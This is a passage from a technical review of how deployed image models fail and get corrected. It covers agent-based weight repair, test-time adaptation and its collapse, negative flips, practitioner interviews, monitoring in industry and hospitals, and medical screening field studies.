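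An AI agent can also look for the fault and write the edit itself. In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) used classifiers, segmentation models and an object detector to test an agent based on the language model Claude Opus 5.5. They planted faults that can occur when engineers move a model to a new system, such as swapped colour channels or weights stored in the wrong order. In most runs, they did not tell the agent whether there was a fault.

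The agent repaired 123 of 162 faulty models, counting a model as repaired if it recovered at least 80% of its lost performance. It left all 21 fault-free models unchanged, but by the calculation used earlier, the true rate of unnecessary edits could still be as high as 13%. No edit lowered a model's score by more than 0.03 points. Two standard remedies, fine-tuning and recomputing the network's normalisation values, often made models worse.

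Repair depended almost entirely on diagnosis. The agent repaired the model in 115 of 124 runs after a correct diagnosis, and in none of 13 after a wrong one. On segmentation and detection models, the agent made 33 repairs out of 48, and a script that Li and colleagues wrote afterwards, when they knew the types of fault, made 30. On five new types of fault, the agent repaired all 15 models and the script repaired 4. The agent's main advantage over the script was therefore that it could find types of fault that were not known in advance.

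These faults were unusually easy to undo because the original weights were good and an exact or nearly exact repair existed. A model trained without images of winter coats has no earlier correct state to restore. Li and colleagues also cite a benchmark by Ropinski and Kranz in which agents changed classifiers' behaviour on request. Accuracy was three to four points lower after the edits.

### Adapting to incoming images

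Test-time adaptation changes a model during use, without labels. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, describe a method that updates a classifier after each batch of images. It has two parts:

1. **Normalisation.** Many networks subtract a feature's average and divide by its typical spread, using values from the training images. Tent uses the values from the current batch instead. Suppose a feature has an average of 10 and a spread of 2 in training, but an average of 4 and a spread of 1 in fog. A value of 5 is high for a foggy image, but the training values turn it into (5 − 10)/2 = −2.5. The batch values turn it into (5 − 4)/1 = 1.
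2. **Entropy minimisation.** Tent then adjusts a scale and a shift for each normalised feature to make the model's predictions more confident. These numbers make up less than 1% of the weights, and the new values apply from the next batch.

Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

With two classes, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give an entropy of 0.67, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.33. Wang and colleagues chose entropy because confident predictions are more often right. On ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, Tent had an error rate of 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for normalisation alone. But when a model trained on handwritten digits was tested on house numbers, Tent raised the error rate from 71.3% to 79.8%.

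Newer tests confirm both the benefits and the harm. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested three methods on small photographs with 75 combinations of corruption type and strength. Tent raised accuracy by an average of 13.3 percentage points, mostly through normalisation, which alone raised it by 12.2 points. At the strongest corruption level, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 81.4%. Each method was harmful in six or seven of the 75 cases, mainly when the corruption was mild and the model was already at least 90% accurate.

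This suggests adapting a model only when there is a reason to. In *To Adapt or Not to Adapt?*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that adapting vision-language models often changed no predictions and sometimes made correct ones wrong. Their method compares the predictions for several altered copies of an image and adapts the model only if they differ enough. It preserved and in some cases improved overall accuracy, even when it skipped nearly 85% of the adaptation.

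### Collapse over long streams

Low entropy is not evidence that a label is right because, as *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) points out, opposite predictions made with equal confidence have the same entropy. A model that is certain every image shows a cat has zero entropy, the lowest possible value.

Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, tested adaptation on streams of 7.5 million ImageNet photographs in which one corruption gradually replaced another. They defined collapse as falling below the accuracy of the same model without adaptation. These are the average accuracies on two levels of difficulty:

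| Method | Easy | Medium |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% |
| Normalisation only | 42.6% | 27.9% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| CoTTA | 14.9% | 7.7% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% |
| RDumb | 49.3% | 38.9% |

EATA skips uncertain and repetitive images and discourages large changes to the weights. It worked well on this network but collapsed on a Vision Transformer, where it scored 38.5% on the medium streams, compared with 42.0% without adaptation. RDumb adapts in a similar way but restores the original weights every 1,000 batches, so errors have little time to build up. It reached 50.2% on the Vision Transformer.

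Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024), in *The Entropy Enigma*, explain why entropy minimisation can first raise accuracy and then lower it. The method makes the features of incoming images form tighter clusters. At first these stay close to the features of the training images, so the last layer can still classify them correctly. After many updates the clusters drift away from the training features, and accuracy falls even though the clusters remain distinct. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026), which studies medical images, adds that a distribution shift can merge the clusters of different classes before adaptation begins, and adaptation then reinforces the wrong grouping.

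Short tests can miss collapse. Guha Majumdar and Saha saw none in a stream of 256 batches, but the streams in the *RDumb* tests were about 117,000 batches long.

CoTTA was meant to prevent collapse by using two copies of the model. One copy, the student, learns from the predictions of the other, the teacher, whose weights slowly follow the student's:

$$\text{teacher}_{\text{new}} = 0.999\times\text{teacher}_{\text{old}} + 0.001\times\text{student}$$

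After 1,000 updates, the original weights make up 37% of the teacher, and after 5,000, 0.7%. The student's mistakes gradually enter the teacher, which then trains the student on them.

*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) tested four methods of this kind on five long streams with two batch sizes. In 21 of the 40 cases, accuracy ended up at least one point below that of the unadapted model. Keeping the teacher's weights fixed reduced this to three cases. But a fixed teacher can also limit useful adaptation. On one long stream of corrupted photographs, it reduced CoTTA's accuracy from 52.8% to 35.4%, though both were above the unadapted model's 18.0%.

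### New errors after a correction

A correction can improve a model's overall accuracy and still introduce errors on images that the old model got right. Researchers call these new errors negative flips, and the corrected errors positive flips. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 images wrong, and a correction fixes 80 of those errors but introduces 30 new ones. The new model makes 50 errors, 20 old and 30 new, so accuracy rises from 90% to 95%. The negative flip rate is 30/1,000, or 3%.

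Accuracy alone would not show this, because repairing 50 images and breaking none would also give 95%. The difference matters to people who have learned when to distrust the old model. The new errors may also be more serious than the repaired ones, for example if the model now misses stop signs but no longer confuses two speed limits.

Some negative flips occur even when the training data does not change. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) explains that two training runs can reach similar error rates but make errors on different images. In many cases, the negative flip rate was of the same order of magnitude as the accuracy gain. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes the risk as greatest when engineers add new classes. Its method tries to preserve the margin by which the model scores the correct class above the others, and it reduced negative flips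 on two standard image collections without lowering accuracy.

A fall in accuracy sets a minimum for the negative flip rate, because every percentage point lost requires at least 1% of images to go from right to wrong. For three of the corrections described above and a further test by Kirichenko and colleagues, on hair colour in portraits, the minimums are:

| Correction | Test images | Accuracy before and after | Negative flips, at least |
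|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining with texture-free copies | Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 76.0% → 74.6% | 1.4% |
| Refitting the last layer | Waterbirds, original mix | 98.1% → 94.2% | 3.9% |
| Refitting the last layer | Portraits, original mix | 95.3% → 91.3% | 4.0% |
| Editing the rule for snow | ImageNet photographs with snow | 92.3% → 91.1% | 1.2% |

With test-time adaptation, the rate of new errors can also grow during use. In most of the experiments by Sójka and colleagues, the usual teacher-student methods mislabelled more and more of the images that the original model had labelled correctly. With a fixed teacher, the rate stayed about the same.

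Engineers can look for negative flips by running the old and new models on the same recent images. Only images where the two models disagree can be negative flips, so only these need labels. In the example above, this would be 110 of the 1,000 images, plus any that both models get wrong in different ways.

### Correction compared with rejection

On the same 1,000 images, the monitor with the middle threshold from the earlier example rejects 150 predictions and leaves 40 errors. The correction leaves 50 errors and rejects nothing. If each rejection counts as 0.2 errors, the monitor's total is 70, as before, so the correction is better. The monitor is better if a rejection counts as less than about 0.07 errors.

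For a single failure group, whether retraining is better than rejection can depend on negative flips elsewhere. The stop-sign detector described earlier made 200 errors on 500 snowy images. At the same penalty, rejecting all 500 counts as 100 errors. If retraining raised accuracy in snow to 90%, 50 errors would remain, so retraining would be better only if it added fewer than 50 net errors on the other 9,500 images, or about 0.5% of them.

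The responses also differ in what they require and who is affected:

| Response | Labels | Delay | Coverage | Who bears the remaining errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection | A sample to set the threshold | Almost none once the monitor is running | Falls | People whose images the model gets confidently wrong; others wait for the fallback |
| Retraining | Many images of the failure group, plus a test set | Collecting, labelling, training and testing | Can stay at 100% | People whose images the new model breaks |
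| Refitting the last layer | A balanced set, usually with the cue labelled | Minutes of computing once the set exists | Can stay at 100% | Often people in common groups, for whom the cue was useful |
| Editing one rule | One or a few examples, plus a test set | Finding the rule and testing the edit | Can stay at 100% | People whose images contain something similar to the edited feature |
| Test-time adaptation | None to adapt, some to check the result | Extra computing during use | Can stay at 100% | Anyone whose images arrive after adaptation goes wrong |

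Correcting a model can shift errors between groups, as it did with the portraits. Refitting raised accuracy for the worst group from 46.9% to 88.3%, but average accuracy fell by four points. If the worst group was blond men, who made up 1% of the portraits, then among 1,000 people in the original mix, errors on blond men fell from about five to one while total errors rose from 47 to 87. This may be justified if blond men are more common where the model is used, or if fairness between groups matters most.

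Even the fastest correction may be too slow for some systems. *Tempora* (2026), which evaluates adaptation methods under time limits, reports that its classifier took about 39 milliseconds to process a batch of 64 images without adaptation. Tent also has to calculate how to change the weights, and any method that normalises by batch has to wait for enough images to form one.

Little direct evidence shows whether adaptation or rejection works better under the same shift. Studies of adaptation usually report accuracy with every image answered, while studies of rejection, such as *Know When to Abstain* (2025), let the model leave some images unanswered. Engineers can use both. For example, a system can reject snowy images from the day someone discovers the problem until a corrected model passes its tests.

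### Monitoring a model while it adapts

Adaptation can interfere with a monitor. Tent makes predictions more confident over time, so a monitor with a fixed confidence threshold may accept more of them even if accuracy has not improved. In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) therefore reset the threshold after each update, using the same 1,000 labelled images from the model's original setting.

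Their monitor uses these thresholds to estimate a minimum error rate for the new images. Let $r$ be the share of images it flags as uncertain, $f$ the share it flags although the model is right, and $m$ the share it misses although the model is wrong. The error rate is exactly

$$e = r - f + m.$$

Without labels, only $r$ is known. But if $f$ exceeds its original value $f_0$ by no more than $m$, then $e$ is at least $r - f_0$. Suppose the monitor flagged 8% of the original images by mistake and now flags 30% of the new ones. At least 22% of the new predictions are then wrong. If the original error rate was 10% and the operator tolerates an increase of five percentage points, the monitor raises an alarm. The full method also allows for chance variation in both samples and averages the error rate over the whole period of use.

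Schirmer and colleagues tested the monitor with four adaptation methods. On heavily corrupted photographs, it raised an alarm within 25 batches for every method. It raised no alarm on ordinary photographs, or on satellite images, where the error rate rose but stayed within the tolerance. When they made Tent collapse by setting its update step far too large, the model soon gave every image the same label, and the monitor detected this shortly afterwards.

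The alarm can come much later if the model fails after a long period of good performance. If the error rate is 10% for 1,000 batches and then jumps to 50%, the average since the start passes 15% only after another 143 batches, even if every error is known. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that this delay may be too long where late detection has very serious consequences. They also note that checking the assumption about $f$ and $m$ requires labelled images from the new setting.

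Adapting a model can also help show how accurate the original was. Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues counted how many of 1,000 images a model labelled differently as it adapted, giving more weight to images it had first labelled confidently. Many changes suggest that the original model was inaccurate on these images. Across 23 collections of images, estimates of the original model's accuracy based on this count were off by an average of 5.75 percentage points. An operator could use such an estimate to decide whether to keep adapting the model, restore its original weights or take it out of service for retraining.

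## Interviews with practitioners about handling failures

In a 2023 study, Balayn and colleagues interviewed 18 people who build machine learning models, for about an hour each, about how they deal with failures. Few of the methods in these experiments came up. The participants worked at 17 companies and public organisations as data scientists, data engineers or software engineers, and their past projects included X-ray diagnosis and checking airport luggage. Four had built a vision model only a few times, seven had less than four years of experience with such models, and seven had more.

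### A room classifier with planted faults

Each participant received the same fictional task. In it, a company wants to help blind people understand the spaces they live in. An intern who has since left built a classifier that labels photographs as bathroom, bedroom, dining room, kitchen or living room. Participants had to decide whether the model was ready for use and, if not, what to improve.

The intern had collected images from the web, added flipped, cropped and brightened copies, and fine-tuned a network already trained on ImageNet. Participants saw the test accuracy, some example images with the model's labels, and a confusion matrix (a table of how often the model gives each label to images of each class).

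Balayn and colleagues built several faults into the example. The web photographs were mostly sharp pictures of fancy rooms, while blind users would photograph ordinary rooms with simple cameras. The test images also came from the web, so test accuracy could not reveal this problem. The images also contained misleading cues. For example, every living room in the training set contained a television, and every living room that the model called a bedroom had a sofa that looked like a bed.

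### What the participants looked for

Most participants began with the confusion matrix and looked at the classes the model mixed up most often. Two experienced participants started with rare errors instead, because they expected to learn more from the hard cases.

A confusion matrix shows only failures that occur in the test images, and few participants considered others. Two, both highly experienced, raised robustness to natural changes in the images, such as darker pictures from a phone. Six were concerned about unknown unknowns, which are unanticipated errors that the model makes with high confidence. Several dismissed distribution shift because they would try to collect representative training images anyway, though that may be difficult when the images have to come from blind people's homes.

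Three quarters of the participants with middle or high experience discussed looking for hidden failures only when prompted. The least experienced were unfamiliar with the idea. Balayn and colleagues find this worrying because the task included strong hints that the training images differed from the users' photographs.

Participants paid more attention to what the model had learned. Seventeen of the 18 discussed whether it relied on sensible visual cues, but they disagreed about whether a wrong cue matters if the answers are right. One stops looking at explanations once a model reaches 99.9% accuracy. A few argued that a strange cue is harmless if the model does well on new images that represent actual use, which is reasonable as long as the images stay representative.

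### Four types of fault

Balayn and colleagues sort the faults that participants considered into four types. Of the examples in the table, only the television is one of the planted faults, and the rest are illustrations.

| Type | Where the fault is | Example | A fix that participants proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | The design of the network | The network is too large for the number of images | Try other network designs |
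| Dataset | The number or content of the images | Every living room has a television | Add images without the cue, or mask it |
| Data-engineering | How people or programs label, scale and alter the images | The images are too small to show a stove | Use larger images |
| Training-parameter | The settings of the training procedure | Confusing two similar rooms carries too small a penalty | Increase the penalty for errors on those classes |

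Highly experienced participants started with the network's design and the number of images per class. They then checked data processing or training settings, and examined the content of the images last. Less experienced participants started with the data, often because they did not know how to change the network. Some wrongly assumed that better data would fix every failure.

The developers interviewed for *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024) also looked at the data first, in their case because they had found training data problems to be the most common cause of poor performance. One said that collecting more data is a common remedy in autonomous driving. Whether to start with the data probably depends on the project, since new images are much easier to get from a fleet of cars than from patients.

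Data-engineering faults are easy to overlook. According to *iNNspector* (2024), another study that included interviews with model developers, a network still learns something from wrongly processed data, and its results are often only slightly worse.

### From symptom to attempted fix

The participants' answers suggest a typical path, shown here for the sofa that looks like a bed:

1. The confusion matrix shows that the model labels many living rooms as bedrooms.
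2. The engineer opens these images, compares them with correctly labelled living rooms, and notices the sofas.
3. A saliency map highlights the sofa. The engineer concludes that the model takes anything shaped like a bed as a sign of a bedroom.
4. The engineer adds more living rooms with such sofas to the training set, retrains the model and checks whether accuracy has risen.

The engineer could have tested the conclusion before retraining, for example by covering the sofa and checking whether the label changed. Only three of the 18 participants described such a test. With structural and training-parameter faults, even experienced participants often had no specific hypothesis. They tried several designs and settings and kept whichever worked best.

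Without a test, a rise in accuracy is hard to interpret, because the new images may have helped for some other reason or the rise may be due to chance. If a model is 80% accurate on 500 test images, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points, so a two-point rise could easily be luck. Even a real improvement on web photographs would not show how well the model works on pictures taken by blind users.

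Participants also suggested training a separate model for the two most confused classes, or adding handwritten rules that override weak predictions. Only one mentioned leaving difficult images to a person. The others mostly tried to correct the model, although rejecting an image might be little trouble here because the system could ask the user to take another photograph.

### Little use of research tools

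Participants used almost none of the tools researchers have developed for finding and fixing failures. The exceptions were saliency maps and TensorBoard, a program that plots training progress. One participant also mentioned t-SNE, a method that places similar images close together on a plot.

Balayn and colleagues attribute this to a lack of awareness, but awareness may not be enough. When the interviewers showed the more experienced participants unfamiliar kinds of explanation, only half could think of a use for them.

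The participants used saliency maps to look for misleading cues, to judge whether training had gone wrong, and to check models a last time before release. Most also used them to explain a model's performance to clients or colleagues. This could give false reassurance, since controlled tests have found that such maps can be poor evidence of what a model relies on.

### When a model is good enough

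Participants disagreed on when to stop. One wanted more than 95% accuracy because users' safety was at stake. Others would compare the model with existing ones or with how often people agree on the labels, and some would leave the decision to the client or to experts in the field.

Participants also excused some errors, such as those a person might make or those on very rare images. One participant would accept a wrong answer if the model gave 60% to "dining room" and 39% to "kitchen". That makes sense if the system withholds uncertain answers, but otherwise the user hears the wrong room.

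None of the participants had a precise way to judge how serious each failure was, so they could not use Chow's rule to choose a rejection threshold. The rule requires knowing how bad a rejection is compared with an error. Leaving the decision to the client therefore makes sense if the client can make this comparison, but an accuracy target alone does not express it.

### How far the findings go

The participants described what they would do with a fictional model. They could not run code or collect images, and they did not face the deadlines and budgets of a real project. Balayn and colleagues recruited them through their own network, professional social networks and referrals, so three out of 18 is not a reliable estimate for the whole profession. The study also did not measure whether the participants who tested their hypotheses built better models.

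The interviews covered only the period before release, and they predate current vision-language tools that can group and describe a model's errors. Engineers may use such tools more now.

A later study, *VibE* (Yuan, Walker and colleagues, 2025), supports the finding about untested hypotheses. The researchers interviewed seven engineers at a technology company about their actual work on vision models. Despite having 4 to 11 years of experience, these engineers also seldom tested a suspected cause before changing the model, the data or the way they measured performance.

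One engineer described a detector that drew inaccurate boxes around burgers. All the burger images with poor boxes also showed other food, and the engineer could not tell whether the fries, the bread, both or neither caused the problem. Yuan and colleagues developed a tool for such cases. It uses CLIP to group similar errors and GPT-4 to suggest what they have in common. An engineer can then search for other images with the suspected feature and check whether the model does worse on them.

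### When a shortcut makes sense

Skipping the test can be reasonable if the attempted fix is cheap. Suppose a test takes time $t$, the fix takes time $R$, and the suspected cause is right with probability $p$. If the test is reliable, doing it first saves time on average when

$$t < (1-p)\,R.$$

Suppose the engineer's guess is right 60% of the time, about the success rate of the students who described failure groups in the experiment by Johnson and colleagues. If collecting and labelling new images takes ten days, acting on an untested guess wastes four days on average, so a one-day test is worthwhile. If the fix is a new training setting that takes half an hour to enter and runs overnight, the test takes more of the engineer's time than it saves.

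This supports the experienced participants' habit of trying different settings before they study the images, but not collecting data on a hunch. Yuan and colleagues note that requests for new data or labels often involve several teams, take significant time and may not help.

Another argument for shortcuts is that no test before release fully predicts how a model will behave in use. The engineers interviewed for *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) evaluate models while releasing them in stages, then keep monitoring them and responding to problems. A team that releases a model to a few users first can learn from real images. However, this is acceptable only if early errors do little harm and someone notices them.

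### Monitoring in industry

Many teams monitor their models after release. In *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries, who worked on many kinds of machine learning, not only vision. Most respondents (77%) said they monitored systems in use. Automated monitoring was the most common approach, at 47%, while 19% monitored manually and 9% relied on user feedback.

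Naveed and colleagues also cite Zimelewicz and colleagues' survey of 188 practitioners, in which most models in use had no monitoring. Both results can be true, because a practitioner who monitors one important model may leave several others unmonitored.

About three quarters of the respondents who monitored had encountered problems in use, compared with about half of those who did not. Monitoring may reveal problems that would otherwise go unnoticed, or teams may start monitoring after something goes wrong. The survey cannot separate these explanations.

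Finding and resolving a problem took one or two days for 44% of respondents and at least three days for about 40%. A system that cannot tolerate errors for that long needs a fallback or a way to reject outputs until the problem is fixed. Respondents also complained about false alarms and said alert thresholds were hard to set.

For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues held seven focus groups with 37 people, mostly in banking and online retail. Teams in six groups tracked statistics of their models' predictions, but teams in only four tracked outcomes such as sales or customer satisfaction. Even when outcomes were available, participants found it hard to attribute changes in these outcomes to the model, because the system and its surroundings kept changing too.

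Alerts about changed data were also hard to interpret. The cause might be a broken data pipeline, a seasonal trend or a real change in customers' behaviour, and the size of the change does not show whether anyone needs to act. Leest and colleagues add that teams often lack recent correct labels to check against. In the survey by Naveed and colleagues, by contrast, missing labels and poor data made up only 8% of reported difficulties, although just a third of participants answered that question.

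### Monitoring in hospitals

Hospitals vary widely in how they check the imaging models they buy. *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (The Pew Charitable Trusts, 2025) reports a 2022 survey of US hospitals. Among hospitals using imaging tools cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, 31% monitored them at set intervals, 34% did so periodically or when issues arose, and 23% did not monitor them. Only 26% had tested every tool on images from their own patients.

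These figures are old, and use of such tools has grown since. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a newer national sample, in which 58.1% of US hospitals monitored AI after introducing it in 2024. That figure is not specific to imaging, so the two surveys do not show whether monitoring of imaging tools has become more or less common.

For *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States in 2024. Ten were not yet monitoring any AI, because many of their projects were still in early testing. The most common monitoring method was to manually compare the model's results with radiologists' reports. Only one participant described using software to extract the diagnoses from the reports, and others doubted that such software was accurate enough.

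Some hospitals give radiologists a button to mark whether they agree with the model. Several participants distrusted this method because busy colleagues do not use it consistently. One said that "you often click the errors rather than the normals". If a model is wrong on 50 of 1,000 scans, and radiologists click on 40 of the errors and 100 of the correct results, the error rate among clicked scans would be 29%, while the true rate is 5%. Clicks can still help engineers collect examples of errors, but they cannot replace a random audit.

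Lack of time was the most common complaint. One radiologist did the monitoring unpaid, and another had received no suggestions from the vendor on how to monitor its product. The participants advised starting with something simple, such as a periodic manual comparison, and improving it later, which is sensible if nobody has time to set up a more elaborate system.

It can also be unclear whose job monitoring is. Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025), in *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, interviewed 21 clinicians, computer scientists and other experts about healthcare AI in general. Nearly all the model failures the interviewees described had been discovered by chance or through occasional checks. One interviewee recalled a hospital laboratory system, apparently not an AI model, that produced wrong results for six months before a researcher noticed.

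Unlike the engineers in the study by Balayn and colleagues, most of these experts knew that changes in data can make a model worse. But they described institutions that put new tools ahead of maintenance for fear of being left behind. Better education about failures would therefore not be enough without paid time for maintenance and a person responsible for it.

Professional bodies have begun to provide guidance. The Royal College of Radiologists recommends checks for hospitals in *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging*, which also describes an audit of collapsed-lung detection as a case study. In 2026 the American College of Radiology approved its first practice parameter for imaging AI, which sets out steps for imaging facilities. It also runs Assess-AI, a registry that tracks how models perform in use. Radiology Business reported in *ACR expands programs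 to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* that four health systems were fully live in the registry and dozens more were preparing to join.

### Tracing a fault at the Mayo Clinic

In *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) describe a more developed system at the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group. Its radiology team has released 17 of its own imaging models, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. The team began systematic monitoring in 2024, with automatic alerts, weekly charts and a yearly review of each model.

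One model outlines arteries in the head and neck on CT scans, so that specialists can make 3D images from them. It often stopped without producing an outline. Specialists reported these cases one at a time, and each seemed to have a different cause. The team found that many came from a new type of CT scanner only after it examined a year's cases together.

The team tested its first explanation and found that the model worked on some scans from the new scanners, so it did not block them all. The failures occurred with very large images and very thin slices, which the new scanners often produced. The team stopped sending the model images larger than 512 × 512 pixels or with slices thinner than 0.5 mm, kept using it on the other scans, and began developing a new model that could handle the new scanners.

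Rejection worked well here because the specialists could draw the outlines themselves. Drawing them by hand took a median of 44 minutes, compared with 19 minutes when they started from the model's outline. The failing runs often lasted more than an hour, so rejecting those scans at the start also saved time.

This fault was easier to detect than most because the model produced no output. When a model outlines the wrong region, the team usually depends on someone noticing and reporting it. For three of the models, the team also stores the outlines that specialists have corrected, and uses them as a record of the errors and as new training examples.

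Counting how often each model ran revealed other problems. One model stopped receiving scans because technologists had changed the scan descriptions, so the team updated the rules that select its images. A prostate model also stopped running after a change in the hospital's computer systems. The team withdrew it instead of repairing the connection because another model already in use could do the same job.

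## Trials and field studies of medical image models

The Mayo Clinic could send a rejected scan to specialists in its own hospital group. Many clinics have no specialist, so a rejection there is a bigger problem. Observers in such clinics can see what happens after a rejection, and audits can measure how often a model is wrong. Experiments with radiologists show how a model's suggestions change their judgement. To learn whether a whole screening programme finds more disease, researchers have to compare large groups of patients.

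### Rejected photographs in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This condition, diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness if doctors don't find it early. In 2020, Thailand had about 4.5 million patients and only 200 retinal specialists, so nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere. Google developed a model that can check these photographs for signs of the disease in less than ten minutes.

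Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used the model. MIT Technology Review reported in *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) that the model rejected more than a fifth of the images. Its developers had trained it on high-quality images and set it to reject photographs below a certain quality, because blurred or dark areas might hide signs of disease. The nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light.

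At first, the clinics told every patient with a rejected image to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses believed some of the rejected images showed no disease and spent time retaking or editing them. The model ran on remote computers, so slow internet connections caused further delays. One nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in its first two hours.

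Under the old system, a specialist would have reviewed the same photograph remotely, without the patient having to travel. Beede and colleagues report that results for normal-looking images typically came back within one or two weeks, while the magazine article gives a wait of up to ten weeks. Patients therefore got their results much sooner if the model accepted their images, but those whose images it rejected had to make a trip they might have avoided under the old system.

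The researchers then changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed each rejected image alongside the patient's medical records before deciding whether a visit was necessary (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). In terms of Chow's rule, this lowered the cost of a rejection, $c$, without changing the model or its threshold.

Field observation can reveal such problems, but it can't show how many of the rejected patients had the disease or how often the model misread the images it accepted. Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, measured accuracy in Thailand's national screening programme. Of 7,651 patients, 31.5% received a referral for disease, an unreadable image or poor eyesight. As a precaution, a retina specialist also checked every image. The model detected 91.4% of sight-threatening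 cases and the specialists detected 84.8%, so sending an image to a specialist doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

### Auditing the model in India

Google's model has also screened more than 600,000 patients in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) audited random samples of these screenings, drawn about once a quarter between 2019 and 2023. Three ophthalmologists graded each image, and the audit kept the 4,537 images on which they reached a consensus.

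The model identified 97.0% of the severe cases among the readable images and correctly ruled out severe disease in 96.4% of the other patients. It graded four severe cases as moderate, which was still enough for a referral, and every patient with severe retinopathy was referred.

The model missed none of the 146 severe cases in the sample, but its true miss rate could be as high as 2% at 95% confidence, by the calculation used earlier for error rates. Brant and colleagues estimate that the programme has referred at least 22,200 patients with severe disease, so a 2% miss rate would mean about 450 missed patients. The model did miss some cases of diabetic macular oedema, a swelling in the central retina. Counting these, it failed to refer 3.7% of patients with sight-threatening disease.

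Rejections were about as common as in Thailand:

| Images judged unreadable for retinopathy | Share |
|---|---|
| By the ophthalmologists | 13.1% |
| By the model | 20.9% |
| By the model, patients aged 60 or under | 14.9% |
| By the model, patients over 60 | 32.5% |

The model rejected 947 images and the ophthalmologists rejected 596, so they could read at least 351 of the images it rejected. Brant and colleagues explain that the developers set the quality threshold to protect diagnostic accuracy, and that each institution could in principle choose its own. A lower threshold would spare some older patients a referral, but the model would then have to diagnose lower-quality images, on which its accuracy is unknown.

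The Indian clinics also had a fallback to try before referring a patient for unreadable photographs. Staff took up to three photographs of each eye without eye drops. If none was readable, they used drops to widen the pupils and tried again. If the eye was still unreadable, they referred the patient.

An audit like this measures accuracy in real use, which neither interviews nor tests on old images can do. But each quarter's sample contained only about eight severe cases, too few to reveal a moderate rise in missed disease. The published figures combine all the quarters, so a temporary drop in accuracy could go unnoticed. The audit also left out images the ophthalmologists could not agree on, which were probably harder than the rest.

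The good results do not extend to other products. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) reports tests of several other models in India. The share of diseased patients they detected ranged from 60% to 98%, and the share of healthy patients they cleared ranged from 14% to 96%. A model that cleared only 14% of healthy patients would refer the other 86%.

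### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

In the Thai and Indian clinics, the system gave no diagnosis for images it rejected. A person who reviews an accepted prediction usually sees the model's answer, which can influence their own.

Dratsch and colleagues tested this effect in 2023 with 27 radiologists, in an experiment that *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes in detail. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms (X-rays of the breast) on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI system. In fact the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The radiologists gave the correct rating this often:

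| Experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong.

Calculations that treat the model and the reviewer as independent can therefore underestimate how many errors remain. Suppose a model mislabels 50 of 1,000 mammograms, and a radiologist who doesn't see its suggestions is right 80% of the time. If the two were independent, the radiologist would correct 40 of the model's errors and leave 10. At the rates in the experiment, a very experienced radiologist who saw the suggestions would leave about 27 of the errors, and an inexperienced one about 40.

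The size of the effect may differ in practice, because the suggestions were wrong in 30% of the later cases, far more often than a useful product's would be. Radiologists might grow suspicious of a system that is wrong this often, or they might trust a better one even more because they rarely see it fail. The experiment does show that the suggestions themselves changed the ratings. This is difficult to show in a hospital, where the cases that mislead a model may also be hard for people.

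According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026), clinicians reading chest X-rays followed an AI system's wrong advice even after researchers told them it was unreliable. In pathology, an AI assistant improved overall performance but led readers to follow its mistakes on hard cases.

Experience may protect better against false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on brain scans. When the AI marked something harmless as an aneurysm, the number of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 19 of 30 to 7 of 30. For very experienced readers it stayed at 19 of 30. These numbers are small, and the experts only had to dismiss a mark they could see, which may be easier than noticing disease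 that the AI has not marked.

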